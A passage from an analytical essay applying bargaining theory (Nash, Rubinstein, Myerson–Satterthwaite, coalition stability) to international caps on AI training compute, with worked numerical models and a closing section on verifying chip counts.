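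If the players always compete after a rejection, the outcome is the same as in Rubinstein's model, and player 1, who proposes first, gets 52.6% with a discount factor of 0.9. In another equilibrium, player 1 gets only 31.6%. Player 1 holds back whenever player 2 has rejected an offer, and player 2 compensates player 1 in the next proposal. This makes rejection more attractive to player 2, so player 1 has to offer more. If the players are patient enough, some equilibria involve delay even though both players have complete information.

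Busch and Wen show that this can't happen if a player who holds back always loses more than the other gains. In a second example, where competing alone gives 0.9 and holding back alone gives −1.1, Rubinstein's outcome is the only equilibrium. The worked model resembles the first example. When the choice is between training 0.25 and one-sixth, a developer that holds back alone loses 0.012 while its rival gains 0.042. If side payments are possible, patient developers that keep training while they talk could therefore end up with any of several deals or a harmful delay.

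### What developers hide

The analysis so far assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. Developers hide at least three things that affect these payoffs. Unreleased models and secret training methods determine how well a developer would do in a race. Its costs, including its chip contracts and promises to investors, determine how much a cap would hurt it. And only its leaders know how much they fear a disaster.

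A developer can gain by hiding its fear of disaster. In the earlier example, only developer 2 puts an extra value of 1 on avoiding disaster, and the two developers race if they fail to agree. If developer 1 knows about this extra value, Nash's solution gives developer 2 a cap of 0.015 and a payoff of 0.84. If developer 2 convinces developer 1 that it has no such fear, they agree on caps of one-sixth each, and developer 2's payoff rises to 0.94.

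However, Developer 1 may suspect a bluff. It would do better in a race against a fearful rival than under equal caps. If equal caps were the only offer, it would refuse them whenever it thought there was more than about a 22% chance that its rival was secretly afraid. It could then end up in a race against a rival that really was fearless, which would leave both worse off.

### Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result

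Better negotiating procedures can't always solve this problem. Suppose developer 1 plans a training run, and developer 2 would pay it to cancel. Developer 1 is then the seller and developer 2 the buyer. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the thing more than the seller does, under these conditions:

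- One seller and one buyer trade a single indivisible thing for money.
- Each knows its own value but only the probability distribution of the other's. The two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere in some range, with no gaps, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both are neutral towards risk, and money is worth the same to them whether or not they trade.
- Either can refuse to take part after learning its own value, and no outsider adds money.

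The result covers every possible set of rules, including haggling, sealed bids and mediation. A seller gains by overstating what the good is worth to it, and a buyer gains by understating it. A procedure must reward both for being honest, and those rewards add up to more than the trade produces.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $1 billion. The expected gain from all worthwhile trades is then about $167 million, but the rewards for honesty total about $333 million, so an outsider would have to contribute the difference. Without that subsidy, the best procedure completes a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $250 million. About 44% of worthwhile deals then fail, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains.

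Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a sealed-bid game that does as well as any procedure can in this example. Both sides name a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. Suppose the run is worth $500 million to developer 1, and cancelling it is worth $700 million to developer 2. In equilibrium, developer 1 asks for $583 million and developer 2 offers only $550 million, so the run goes ahead.

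It is debatable how far this applies to compute caps. If each side has only a few possible values, efficient trade may be possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's own counterexample, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can also trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. Developers' values are probably not independent either, because both depend on how dangerous the training run is.

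An outside subsidy is also more plausible here than in an ordinary sale, because other countries would benefit from a lower risk of disaster and might contribute money or chips to close the gap. An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a 1991 result by McAfee that an uninformed third party can make efficient trade possible when the expected gains are large, as the gains from avoiding a catastrophe could well be.

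### Delay as a way to prove strength

Without such help, a party may have to prove its position by waiting. Muthoo describes strikes and wars as costly delays that credibly convey private information. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein review a model of this process by Anat Admati and Motty Perry. Player 1 loses 5% of the surplus with each month of delay. Player 2 loses 10% if it is weak and 2% if it is strong, and only player 2 knows which it is.

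If player 1 thinks the probability that its rival is weak is above two-thirds, it demands the whole surplus. A weak rival accepts immediately. A strong one waits ten months, just long enough that a weak rival would lose the whole surplus by imitating it. Player 1 then concedes the whole surplus, of which the strong player keeps 80% after losses from the delay. If the two are racing in the meantime, they endanger everyone for ten months so that the strong player can show it isn't weak.

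The prediction depends on what player 1 infers from an unexpected offer or silence. With other assumptions about those inferences, the same game can have many equilibria, some with immediate agreement and some with long delays. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein said the most pressing challenge in their field was to develop a properly founded theory of bargaining under incomplete information.

### Myerson's extension of Nash's solution

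A mediator who doesn't know the parties' payoffs can't calculate Nash's solution, but can still recommend a rule whose outcome depends on the facts. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) extends Nash's solution to such rules. One of its axioms extends the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Another requires that only the combination of probabilities and payoffs matter, and a third uses a random choice of which party dictates the terms as a standard of fairness. The resulting rules give neither party a reason to lie, and are fair and efficient in terms of "virtual" payoffs, which rescale each party's real ones.

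*Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) illustrates the idea with a chip supplier and a laptop maker. Each privately knows whether it will have old or new technology, and thinks the other is equally likely to have either. Profits will be $15 million if both have new technology, $9 million if only the laptop maker does, and $12 million otherwise. The supplier is risk-averse and the laptop maker is risk-neutral.

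Applying Nash's solution separately to each case would give the supplier a third of the profit, so a supplier with a new chip would get $4 million or $5 million, depending on its partner's technology. That exposes the supplier to a pointless risk. Under Myerson's solution, the supplier gets $4.5 million with a new chip and $3.5 million with an old one, whatever technology its partner has.

De Clippel and colleagues also show that a form of haggling can lead to this solution. Each side proposes a contract, then either insists on it or is willing to accept the other's. Insisting brings some risk of disagreement. As that risk becomes small, the efficient outcomes are Myerson's solutions, under some technical conditions. With no private information, the same game leads to Nash's solution.

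This result requires the hidden facts to become verifiable by the time the parties carry out the contract. A treaty could therefore make caps depend on what evaluators later find in each developer's unreleased models. It couldn't make them depend on how much each party fears disaster, because no inspector can measure that.

### Whether openness makes a race safer

Revealing capabilities would make a deal easier to calculate, but it would also change the race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that trade safety for speed. Each state chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance is its research capability minus that level. Better performance makes winning more likely. The winner deploys the technology, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that hurts both states.

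The race model covers three situations: neither state knows any capabilities, each knows only its own, or both know both. The race is always at least as dangerous when each state knows only its own capability as when neither knows any. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to think that cutting corners on safety will help.

Making both states' capabilities public leads them to compete less if the gap is wide, but to cut safety to win if they are close. If the better performer always wins and the loser misses out on 90% of the prize, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.11, which means an 89% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.9, it takes no risk.

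Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the paper's main illustration, public information is safer than private information when luck plays a large part in who wins, but more dangerous when even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American missile programme of the late 1950s, which expanded rapidly because the Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviets had four. Secrecy encouraged the build-up, but this does not show that the missiles were built less safely. The launch of Sputnik is a better example of how public news of a close race can intensify it, since it prompted Washington to speed up a satellite project it had neglected.

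If closely matched rivals disclose their capabilities, their race could become more dangerous. That would make a deal more valuable, but it would also expose them to more risk until they signed one. However, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* found that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop too. When they can't monitor each other well, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will give way.

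### When developers disagree about the risk

Two developers could share all their evidence and still disagree about the risk. Such a disagreement differs from private information, because neither developer is hiding a fact that would change the other's mind. Nash's solution still applies if each developer's payoff uses its own estimate of the risk.

Suppose developer 1 accepts the worked model's risk of X, while developer 2 believes the true risk is half as high. Developer 2 therefore calculates its payoff as (1 − X/2)√x₂. Caps of one-sixth each are worth 0.272 to developer 1 and 0.340 to developer 2, even though the caps and the benefits of compute are the same for both.

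But developer 2 also finds racing more attractive. In a race, it would use 0.625 and developer 1 would cut back to 0.125. Developer 2 would value that outcome at 0.494 and developer 1 would value it at 0.088. Developer 2 would therefore refuse a cap of one-sixth each. It would also refuse every other common cap, since the best one would be worth only 0.385 to it.

| If the talks fail | Cap on developer 1 | Cap on developer 2 | Risk as developer 1 sees it | Risk as developer 2 sees it |
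|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.065 | 0.500 | 57% | 28% |
| Neither trains | 0.211 | 0.211 | 42% | 21% |

If the alternative to a deal is a race, Nash's solution gives the optimist nearly eight times as much compute as the pessimist. If neither can train without a deal, it gives both the same cap, which lies between the common caps they would each prefer, 0.167 and 0.333. In that case, the two can compromise without agreeing on who is right about the risk.

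If the alternative is a race, optimism improves a developer's deal even when it is mistaken. Suppose developer 1 is right about the risk. Developer 2's cap of 0.500 is then worth about 0.31 to it, compared with the 0.272 it would get if both accepted developer 1's estimate. If the talks failed, the mistake would hurt developer 2, because the race would be worth only 0.198 to it, not the 0.25 it expects. Every developer therefore has a reason to play down the danger during negotiations, and one that claims to disagree about the risk may privately share the other's fear. Statements made before the negotiations, or to a different audience, would be better evidence of what a developer believes.

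Sincere disagreement can also help negotiators, because they can bet on it. Suppose developer 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that evaluators will find a specified warning sign within a year, and developer 2 thinks the chance is 20%. If developer 2 promises to accept a lower cap should the sign appear, it expects to lose half as much from the promise as it would if it shared developer 1's view. Developer 1 could offer a higher cap in the meantime, and both would expect to gain. De Clippel and colleagues note that their results on such conditional contracts extend to parties with different beliefs. The bet has to be on a warning sign because nobody could collect on a bet about a catastrophe.

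### Commitments that collide

Rubinstein's game rules out empty threats, but negotiators can make some threats credible by making it more damaging to themselves to back down. Muthoo's example is a government that stirs up public opinion against concessions before trade talks. The more breaking its word would hurt the government, the stronger its position becomes. Trump's public opposition to "globalist regulation" of AI could work this way, whether or not he intended it as a bargaining tactic.

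The danger is that both sides commit to a minimum payoff. Suppose the two identical developers would race without an agreement, and each can publicly commit to accepting no payoff below 0.28. That payoff corresponds to a cap of about 0.176 for itself and 0.157 for its rival.

| | Payoff of developer 1 | Payoff of developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| Only developer 1 commits | 0.280 | 0.264 |
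| Both commit | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Each side wants to be the only one that commits. If they choose at the same time and use the same strategy, each commits with a probability of about 36% in equilibrium, so both commit and end up racing about 13% of the time. This happens even though both know each other's payoffs and prefer many available deals to a race.

Nash studied an extreme version in 1953, in which both sides make final demands simultaneously. Any efficient division can then be an equilibrium, because each side's best response is to demand whatever the other leaves. But if the sides are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, the equilibria that can lead to agreement approach Nash's solution as the uncertainty shrinks. Larger demands raise the risk of getting nothing, and each side weighs that risk against its potential gain.

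Making commitments harder to break doesn't necessarily discourage people from making them recklessly. Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that when negotiators don't know in advance how hard it will be to back down, making it harder doesn't necessarily reduce the chance of an impasse.

AI systems that negotiate for developers might make firmer commitments than any government can. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni considers two AI agents that can bind themselves before they bargain over a resource such as compute. If they lock in incompatible demands, each falls back on its outside option, which could mean conflict. They can also make conditional commitments, such as demanding everything if the other would provably give in and otherwise accepting no less than half. An agent could also commit to renegotiate if its demand clashed with the other's. The model leaves out private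 information, but the agents may mispredict each other's commitments, so even very capable negotiators could lock themselves into a conflict that neither wanted.

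## Caps among three or more developers

Nash's solution extends to any number of parties. For n developers, it selects the agreement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

The axioms and the conditions on the feasible set stay the same, but the formula allows only two outcomes: either all n developers sign, or no caps bind anyone and each developer gets its disagreement payoff. This is hardly a restriction with two developers, since nobody can sign a treaty alone. With three, however, two can agree on caps without the third. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) criticize applied work for considering only what individuals could get by refusing, and ignoring what groups could get by walking out together.

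### Racing and capping with n developers

In the worked model, a racing developer's best choice satisfies 1 − X = 2xᵢ. If n identical developers race, X = nxᵢ, so each uses 1/(n + 2). Under a common cap of x, each gets (1 − nx)√x, which is largest at x = 1/(3n). Nash's solution selects these caps because the developers are identical and the feasible set is still convex.

| Developers | Compute of each in a race | Risk from racing | Payoff from racing | Cap on each | Payoff under the caps |
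|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 60% | 0.179 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 67% | 0.136 | 0.083 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 83% | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.122 |

A full agreement keeps the risk at one-third regardless of the number of developers, while racing becomes more dangerous as that number grows. A deal raises payoffs by 9% for two developers and more than doubles them for ten. But in a larger group, each developer also has more to gain from racing ahead while the others hold back.

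### When one of three stays out

Suppose developer 3 refuses to sign and the other two cap their compute together. They choose the common level y that maximizes (1 − x₃ − 2y)√y, which gives 2y = (1 − X)/2, where X = x₃ + 2y is total compute. Developer 3's best choice is x₃ = (1 − X)/2, so the pair together uses as much as developer 3. Each member of the pair uses 0.125, and developer 3 uses 0.25.

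Compared with a three-way race, the pair cuts its total by 0.15 and the outsider adds 0.05. The risk falls from 60% to 50%, and most of the benefit goes to the outsider. The table also shows a version in which each developer puts an extra value of 1 on avoiding disaster.

| Arrangement | Payoff in the worked model | Payoff with the extra value on avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.179 | 0.965 |
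| Two cap together: each of the two | 0.177 | 0.985 |
| Two cap together: the outsider | 0.250 | 1.102 |
| All three accept caps | 0.222 | 1.073 |

In the original version, the outsider gets 0.25 only if the other two keep a cap that leaves them slightly worse off than racing, so they would rather drop it. A developer that foresees this signs, because signing gives it 0.222 and a race gives it 0.179.

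The extra fear of disaster reverses this because the two remaining developers now prefer their cap to a race. They keep the cap, so the third does better by staying out and free riding on it. The favorable result for three developers therefore depends on the unrealistic assumption that a disaster is no worse than having no models.

### What those left behind would do

Game theorists call a group that makes its own agreement a coalition. An agreement is in the core if no coalition could leave it and make all its members better off. This definition is incomplete for compute caps, because a coalition's payoff depends on how much everyone else trains after it leaves.

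One version of the core assumes that when a group leaves a deal, the remaining developers do it as much harm as they can. In the worked model, they could threaten to train until disaster was certain, which would deter groups from leaving almost any deal. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, see no reason why anyone would behave in this "bloodthirsty fashion", or why a departing group should fear it.

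In their work on pollution treaties, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assume a milder response, in which the remaining countries stop cooperating and each follows its own interest if a coalition leaves. Under this assumption, caps of 1/(3n) are in the core of the worked model for any number of developers, because any departure would bring back most of the race.

Scott Barrett was much more pessimistic in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which found that treaties without an outside enforcer can do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share the resource. Researchers in this area usually test a treaty by checking whether a member would gain by leaving if the other members went on cooperating. In the worked model with three or more developers, every cap fails this test, however few of them sign it. For example, if three out of four developers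 cap together, each gets 0.144, but one that left would get 0.179 if the other two kept their cap.

Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, trace the disagreement to these opposite assumptions. They argue that tolerating a defector makes sense only if the defector is unimportant. If it pollutes heavily or was paying for much of the clean-up, the others do better by threatening to break apart. They expect this threat to stop it from leaving, but Barrett doesn't find the threat credible.

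Working out what the others would do is better than assuming it. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) does this by letting coalitions form one after another. Each coalition is permanent once formed and predicts which others will follow. In the paper's example, a region that does z units of pollution control bears a cost of z²/2, and every region benefits equally from the total.

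- Three regions all cooperate. Each gets 4.5, and staying out would bring no more.
- Four regions don't. One stays out and gets 9.5 instead of 8, because the other three still find it worthwhile to cooperate.
- Five regions cooperate again. If one stayed out, the other four would split into one and three, leaving it with 10.5 instead of 12.5.

After that, full cooperation returns only with eight regions and then with 13. Their 1997 paper finds a similar pattern among identical firms that could form a cartel, with full agreement impossible for five to eight firms but possible for nine. Full agreement lasts when smaller agreements are too unstable for an outsider to free-ride on.

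In the worked model, the 2001 procedure results in every developer accepting a cap when there are three developers, but not when there are four. If one of the four stays out, the other three get 0.144 each by capping together, compared with 0.136 from a race. None of these three would leave too, because the remaining two would then drop their cap. So the fourth developer gets 0.25 by staying out, more than the 0.192 it would get by signing. It trains as much as the other three combined, and the risk is 50%. With five developers, four accept caps and one stays out.

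| If one developer leaves, the others | Three developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Race separately (Chander and Tulkens) | All accept caps | All accept caps |
| Keep capping together (Barrett) | No cap is stable | No cap is stable |
| Do what suits them best, as everyone foresees (Ray and Vohra) | All accept caps | Three accept caps and one stays out |

The three might not tolerate the outsider. Going back to racing would lower their payoffs by about 6%, but if it persuaded the fourth to sign, they would end up with 0.192 instead of 0.144. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defends the threat to resume racing in this way, assuming that coalitions can merge as well as break apart and that their members care about the final outcome. That seems closer to how treaties work than assuming that coalitions are permanent. But racing to put pressure on the outsider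 is dangerous, and the outsider might wait for the others to give up first.

The three could also persuade the outsider to join by offering it a higher cap. With a cap of about 0.141 for the outsider and 0.064 for each of the others, the outsider would still get a payoff of 0.25, and the others would each get 0.169. All four developers would then want to be the last to sign, since the last one gets more than twice as much compute as each of the others.

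A weaker cap reduces the incentive to leave. According to Chander and Tulkens, Barrett argued in a 2003 book that a shallow treaty with many members can be better than a deep one with few. They think the supporting model, in which all countries are identical, is not enough to prove this. The worked model gives the idea some support. If four developers cap themselves at 0.083, one that leaves while the others keep to the cap gains 30%, compared with only 9% if the cap is 0.12. The risk with all four at 0.12 is 48%, slightly lower than with three at 0.083 and one outside.

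### Groups with a better alternative

Vohra and Ray extend Nash's solution to cover walkouts by groups. They rule out any deal that a group would leave, then choose the remaining deal that maximizes Nash's product of each party's gain over its own disagreement payoff. They don't subtract what a group could get by leaving, so a group's alternative, like an individual's outside option, makes no difference unless it beats the deal.

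Three developers have a total payoff of 1 to share, and each gets nothing alone. Nash's solution gives each a third. If any two could get 0.6 by leaving together, the split stays the same, because 0.3 each is less than a third. If any two could get 0.8, the solution becomes 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The rule has to treat identical developers unequally, because any pair in which neither member gets at least 0.4 would leave.

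This could happen among AI companies. Vohra and Ray describe a research race in which partners raise each other's productivity. If the benefits of partnership are large enough, any two firms can overpower the third, so a project that includes all three has to favour two of them. By contrast, in their pollution example with three identical countries, a single country can gain by leaving. It gets 3.495 by staying out and 3.464 from full cooperation, so no division can satisfy all three.

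Their cartel example resembles the original worked model. Suppose three identical firms earn 9 each when they compete and 12 each when they all collude. If only two collude, they earn 8 each, less than they would by competing, so a firm that leaves the cartel can expect it to collapse. The full cartel can fail when firms have different costs. In one of their examples, it earns 121 in total, but the amounts each firm would earn by being the only one to leave add up to 121.78, so the full agreement is impossible even though the shortfall is less than 1%.

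### Alternating offers with more than two parties

Rubinstein's game of alternating offers has a single equilibrium with two players, but not when three players must all agree. Polanski and Lazarova, in *Dynamic Multilateral Markets*, credit Avner Shaked with first pointing this out.

Suppose three players are dividing a pie of size 1 and their discount factor is at least one-half. Any division can then be an equilibrium, even 98%, 1% and 1%. If the proposer offers something other than the expected division, at least one of the other two gets less than half. The players expect that someone who rejects such an offer will receive the whole pie in the next round, which is worth at least half a pie now. That player therefore rejects the offer, and the proposer gains nothing by making it. The same kind of expectation supports giving the whole pie to the player who rejected.

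Vijay Krishna and Roberto Serrano restored a single equilibrium in 1996 by changing the rules. Anyone who accepts an offer takes their share and leaves, and the proposer continues bargaining only with those who refused. With three players, let y be the share offered to each responder. If one accepts and the other refuses, the one who refused plays Rubinstein's two-player game with the proposer for the remaining 1 − y. It makes the next proposal, so refusing is worth δ(1 − y)/(1 + δ), where δ is the discount factor. Setting this equal to y gives

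y = δ/(1 + 2δ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 35.7% and each responder gets 32.1%. As the discount factor approaches 1, everyone's share approaches one-third, which is Nash's solution. *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* reaches the same result through a series of two-party sessions, with one player leaving with an agreed share after each session.

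These results depend on the bargaining rules. In *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, Baliga and Serrano (2001) found that several outcomes become possible again if each responder learns only its own share. Secret bilateral deals over caps would create this situation. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) notes that Nash's axioms extend easily to several parties, but no model of how those parties haggle has become standard.

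Compute caps also fit the exit rule badly, because a developer that accepts a cap is still exposed to everyone else's training, whereas someone who leaves with a third of a pie doesn't care how the others divide the rest. If one of three developers accepted a cap of one-ninth and the other two then failed to agree and raced, that developer would get 0.148, less than the 0.179 from racing. Negotiators could settle total compute first and then let developers sign for shares of it one at a time. Early signers would still want their caps to lapse if the others didn't sign, so the deal would again need everyone's consent.

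### Laggards and newcomers

A cap between two leading developers may work even if others don't join. Suppose developers 1 and 2 have plenty of chips and jointly cap their compute, while developer 3 stays out and uses as much of its limited chip stock as it wants.

| Chips of the outsider | Each leader if all race | Each leader under a two-party cap | Outsider under the two-party cap | Risk under the two-party cap |
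|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.231 | 0.252 | 0.142 | 37% |
| 0.10 | 0.213 | 0.232 | 0.190 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 0.179 | 0.195 | 0.239 | 47% |
| No limit | 0.179 | 0.177 | 0.250 | 50% |

The two leaders gain from their cap as long as the outsider has chips for less than about 0.24. The outsider would use 0.20 in a three-way race, so it can wipe out their gain only if it has enough spare chips to expand substantially when they hold back. Including a laggard with chips for 0.05 could raise everyone's payoff by at most 0.4%. Including one with chips for 0.20 could raise it by up to 5.6%, but that laggard also gets much more from staying out and would demand better terms. The leaders could therefore start without the smallest laggards, but they should bring in any that are growing fast before they can demand better terms.

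Newcomers create a conflict among existing members. If a fourth identical developer joins a three-party deal, Nash's solution cuts each cap from 0.111 to 0.083, and the original members' payoffs fall by 13%. Those members would probably prefer to keep newcomers from obtaining chips at all. Promising equal caps to everyone who joins could also encourage countries to start training programmes just to claim one. Letting newcomers buy permits from existing members would avoid both problems, though poorer countries might see it as a tax on joining late.

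### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can also offer technology to a laggard. In the earlier two-party case, where developer 2 has chips for only 0.10, developer 1's payoff rises from 0.329 to 0.385 if developer 2 stops training. Developer 2 would accept if access to developer 1's models gave it about half the benefit developer 1 gets from them. Developer 1 would offer that access as long as sharing reduced its payoff by less than 15%.

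*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether such a bargain can enforce itself. In its model, two states decide in each period whether to do AI research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader does not share transformative AI. If either state breaks the bargain, the bargain ends for good, and the two race unless the laggard is too far behind for racing to be worthwhile.

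The bargain works only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. When it is three or more behind, the leader no longer considers it enough of a threat to share anything. Both cooperate only at a gap of two. The bargain also requires high stakes. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader would not share at any gap because it no longer feared a race.

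A leader has little reason to pay a laggard not to race. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, and once it can't threaten to race, the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing while it still can. Sharing technology instead of money avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat. Its advantage over money is greatest when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off, because a laggard has less time to benefit from what it receives if transformative AI is near.

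The bargain can sometimes work without full monitoring. If the laggard can do research secretly, it may still choose not to, because research costs money and an accident would reveal the secret work. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can share one at fixed intervals. A run of bad luck may then leave it with nothing to share, and the laggard can't tell that apart from cheating.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them. The original American and Soviet draft offered these states little in return. Several that could have built a bomb within years insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, and the superpowers added it. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but security guarantees from allies also help explain this. Some studies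 find that civilian assistance makes a country more likely to pursue a bomb. Shared AI technology would be at least as easy to turn to a forbidden use as civilian nuclear technology.

This kind of bargain also leaves the leader free to keep developing. It reduces accidents by reducing the number of racers, but the laggard has to accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first. A government that expected to be dominated as a result would want a cap on the leader too.

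### Companies inside states

Treating a state and its companies as one developer is convenient but often wrong. Stafford and Trager justify it by noting that a state usually has better access to its own companies' technology than its rivals do, and can use export controls, informal pressure or even nationalization. But a compute cap also requires the state to make its companies train less than they want to.

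Suppose two states each have two identical companies. A state can cap its companies' training compute at the level that is best for the pair, or set no cap. The table shows the payoff to each of the state's companies.

| | The other state caps its companies | The other state doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The state caps its companies | 0.177 | 0.126 |
| The state doesn't | 0.179 | 0.136 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the states. Reciprocal domestic caps raise each company's payoff from 0.136 to 0.177, about 70% of the gain from a full agreement on caps of 0.083. They could therefore be a good first step even if the two governments can't agree on a joint total. A government that starts alone, as the AI Futures Project recommends for the United States, would lower its own companies' payoffs by 7% and raise their foreign rivals' payoffs by 31% until the other government followed.

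The states would also have to decide who counts as a party. Suppose one state has three leading companies and the other has one, and all four companies are identical. If each company counts as a party, Nash's solution gives every company a cap of 0.083, and the first state gets three times as much compute as the second. If the two states count as equal parties, each state gets 0.167. The three companies then get 0.056 each, while their foreign rival gets three times as much as any of them. The axioms don't determine which count is right, and the first state would prefer to count companies while the second would prefer to count states.

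National caps would give each of the three companies a payoff of 0.157, compared with 0.136 from racing, so they should accept the caps if the alternative is a race. But they would get 0.192 if the negotiators counted companies instead of countries, and they might lobby their government to hold out for that. Domestic opposition can persist long after a government signs an agreement, as it did in Japan after the Washington Naval Treaty.

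## Verifying and enforcing a cap as compute grows

Nash's solution assumes that agreements are binding, but no court can make Washington or Beijing keep to a compute cap. Without an outside enforcer, a cap lasts only if neither side gains by breaking it. A bargaining rule must then choose among the caps that meet this condition, and the cap it would otherwise select may not be one of them.

### Caps that neither side would break

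Suppose the two identical developers in the worked model agree on caps of one-sixth each. If developer 2 complies, developer 1's most profitable secret breach is to train with (1 − 1/6)/3 = 0.278. Its payoff rises from 0.272 to 0.556 × √0.278 = 0.293. Suppose also that inspectors have a probability q of catching the breach before it pays off, and that both developers then go back to racing, for 0.25 each. Developer 1 complies only if

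0.272 ≥ 0.250q + 0.293(1 − q)

With unrounded payoffs, q must be at least 48%.

Valuing future payoffs can also deter developers from cheating. If the payoffs recur every year and a breach is always discovered after a year, a developer that cheats gains 0.021 once and loses 0.022 in every later year. The caps then hold if both developers have a discount factor of at least 0.48 a year.

Less effective inspectors can still support higher caps:

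| Chance of catching a breach | Lowest equal caps that hold | Payoff of each developer | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 (the race) | 0.250 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.232 | 0.258 | 46% |
| 25% | 0.205 | 0.267 | 41% |
| 48% | 0.167 | 0.272 | 33% |

When restricted to enforceable caps, Nash's solution selects the ones in the table. Even poor inspections can enforce a cap just below the racing level, because a party gains almost nothing by breaching it.

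Inspections must be better when the developers are unequal. If developer 2 has chips for only 0.10, the Nash solution caps developer 1 at 0.248 and developer 2 at 0.086. Inspectors must then have a 60% chance of catching a violation by developer 1 and a 68% chance of catching one by developer 2, because either developer would lose very little by returning to racing.

With a harsher punishment, a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter a breach. If a breach locked everyone's chips, leaving both developers with zero, a 7% chance of catching it would be enough to protect equal caps of one-sixth. But the lock would have to be automatic, like the mutual veto over chips, whereas the threat to race is credible on its own.

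Long-lasting agreements are easier to enforce but may be harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) points out that states must first choose one of many possible treaties and then enforce it. If they expect the treaty to last, they have more to lose by cheating, but also more reason to hold out for good terms.

### What inspectors can measure

Compute would be much easier to check than what a model can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that current techniques can't reliably verify a model's inner workings. But inspectors can count chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The brief says inspectors could verify several things now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and serving users.

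An upper bound on compute is often enough to verify a FLOP cap. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and running time gives the most compute a training run could have used. Inspectors could fit existing data centres with tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors, which record how much energy chips use and how they communicate, but not what they compute. The same chips can train new models or run old ones, so a developer could be training while claiming to serve customers. Inspectors would find it hard to tell the two apart without learning the developer's secrets.

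Experts disagree about whether security features built into chips could settle such questions between rival states. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, optimists expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. Simpler methods, such as audits, whistleblower protection and data centres that both sides build and guard together, wouldn't have to wait for new chips.

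Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing the use of known chips to break the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two technically feasible. Inspectors can shut down a monitored data centre as a last resort, and they can track new chips because only a few companies make the essential parts and machines.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. It missed every smaller one, and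 a hundred H100s can fit in a 12-metre container.

Whether hidden chips matter depends on the cap. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. Satellites alone therefore aren't enough to enforce the strictest proposed cap. Enforcing it would require a nearly complete inventory of chips, which is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes locating existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory and monitoring how their owners use them.

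### Can arms control work for AI?

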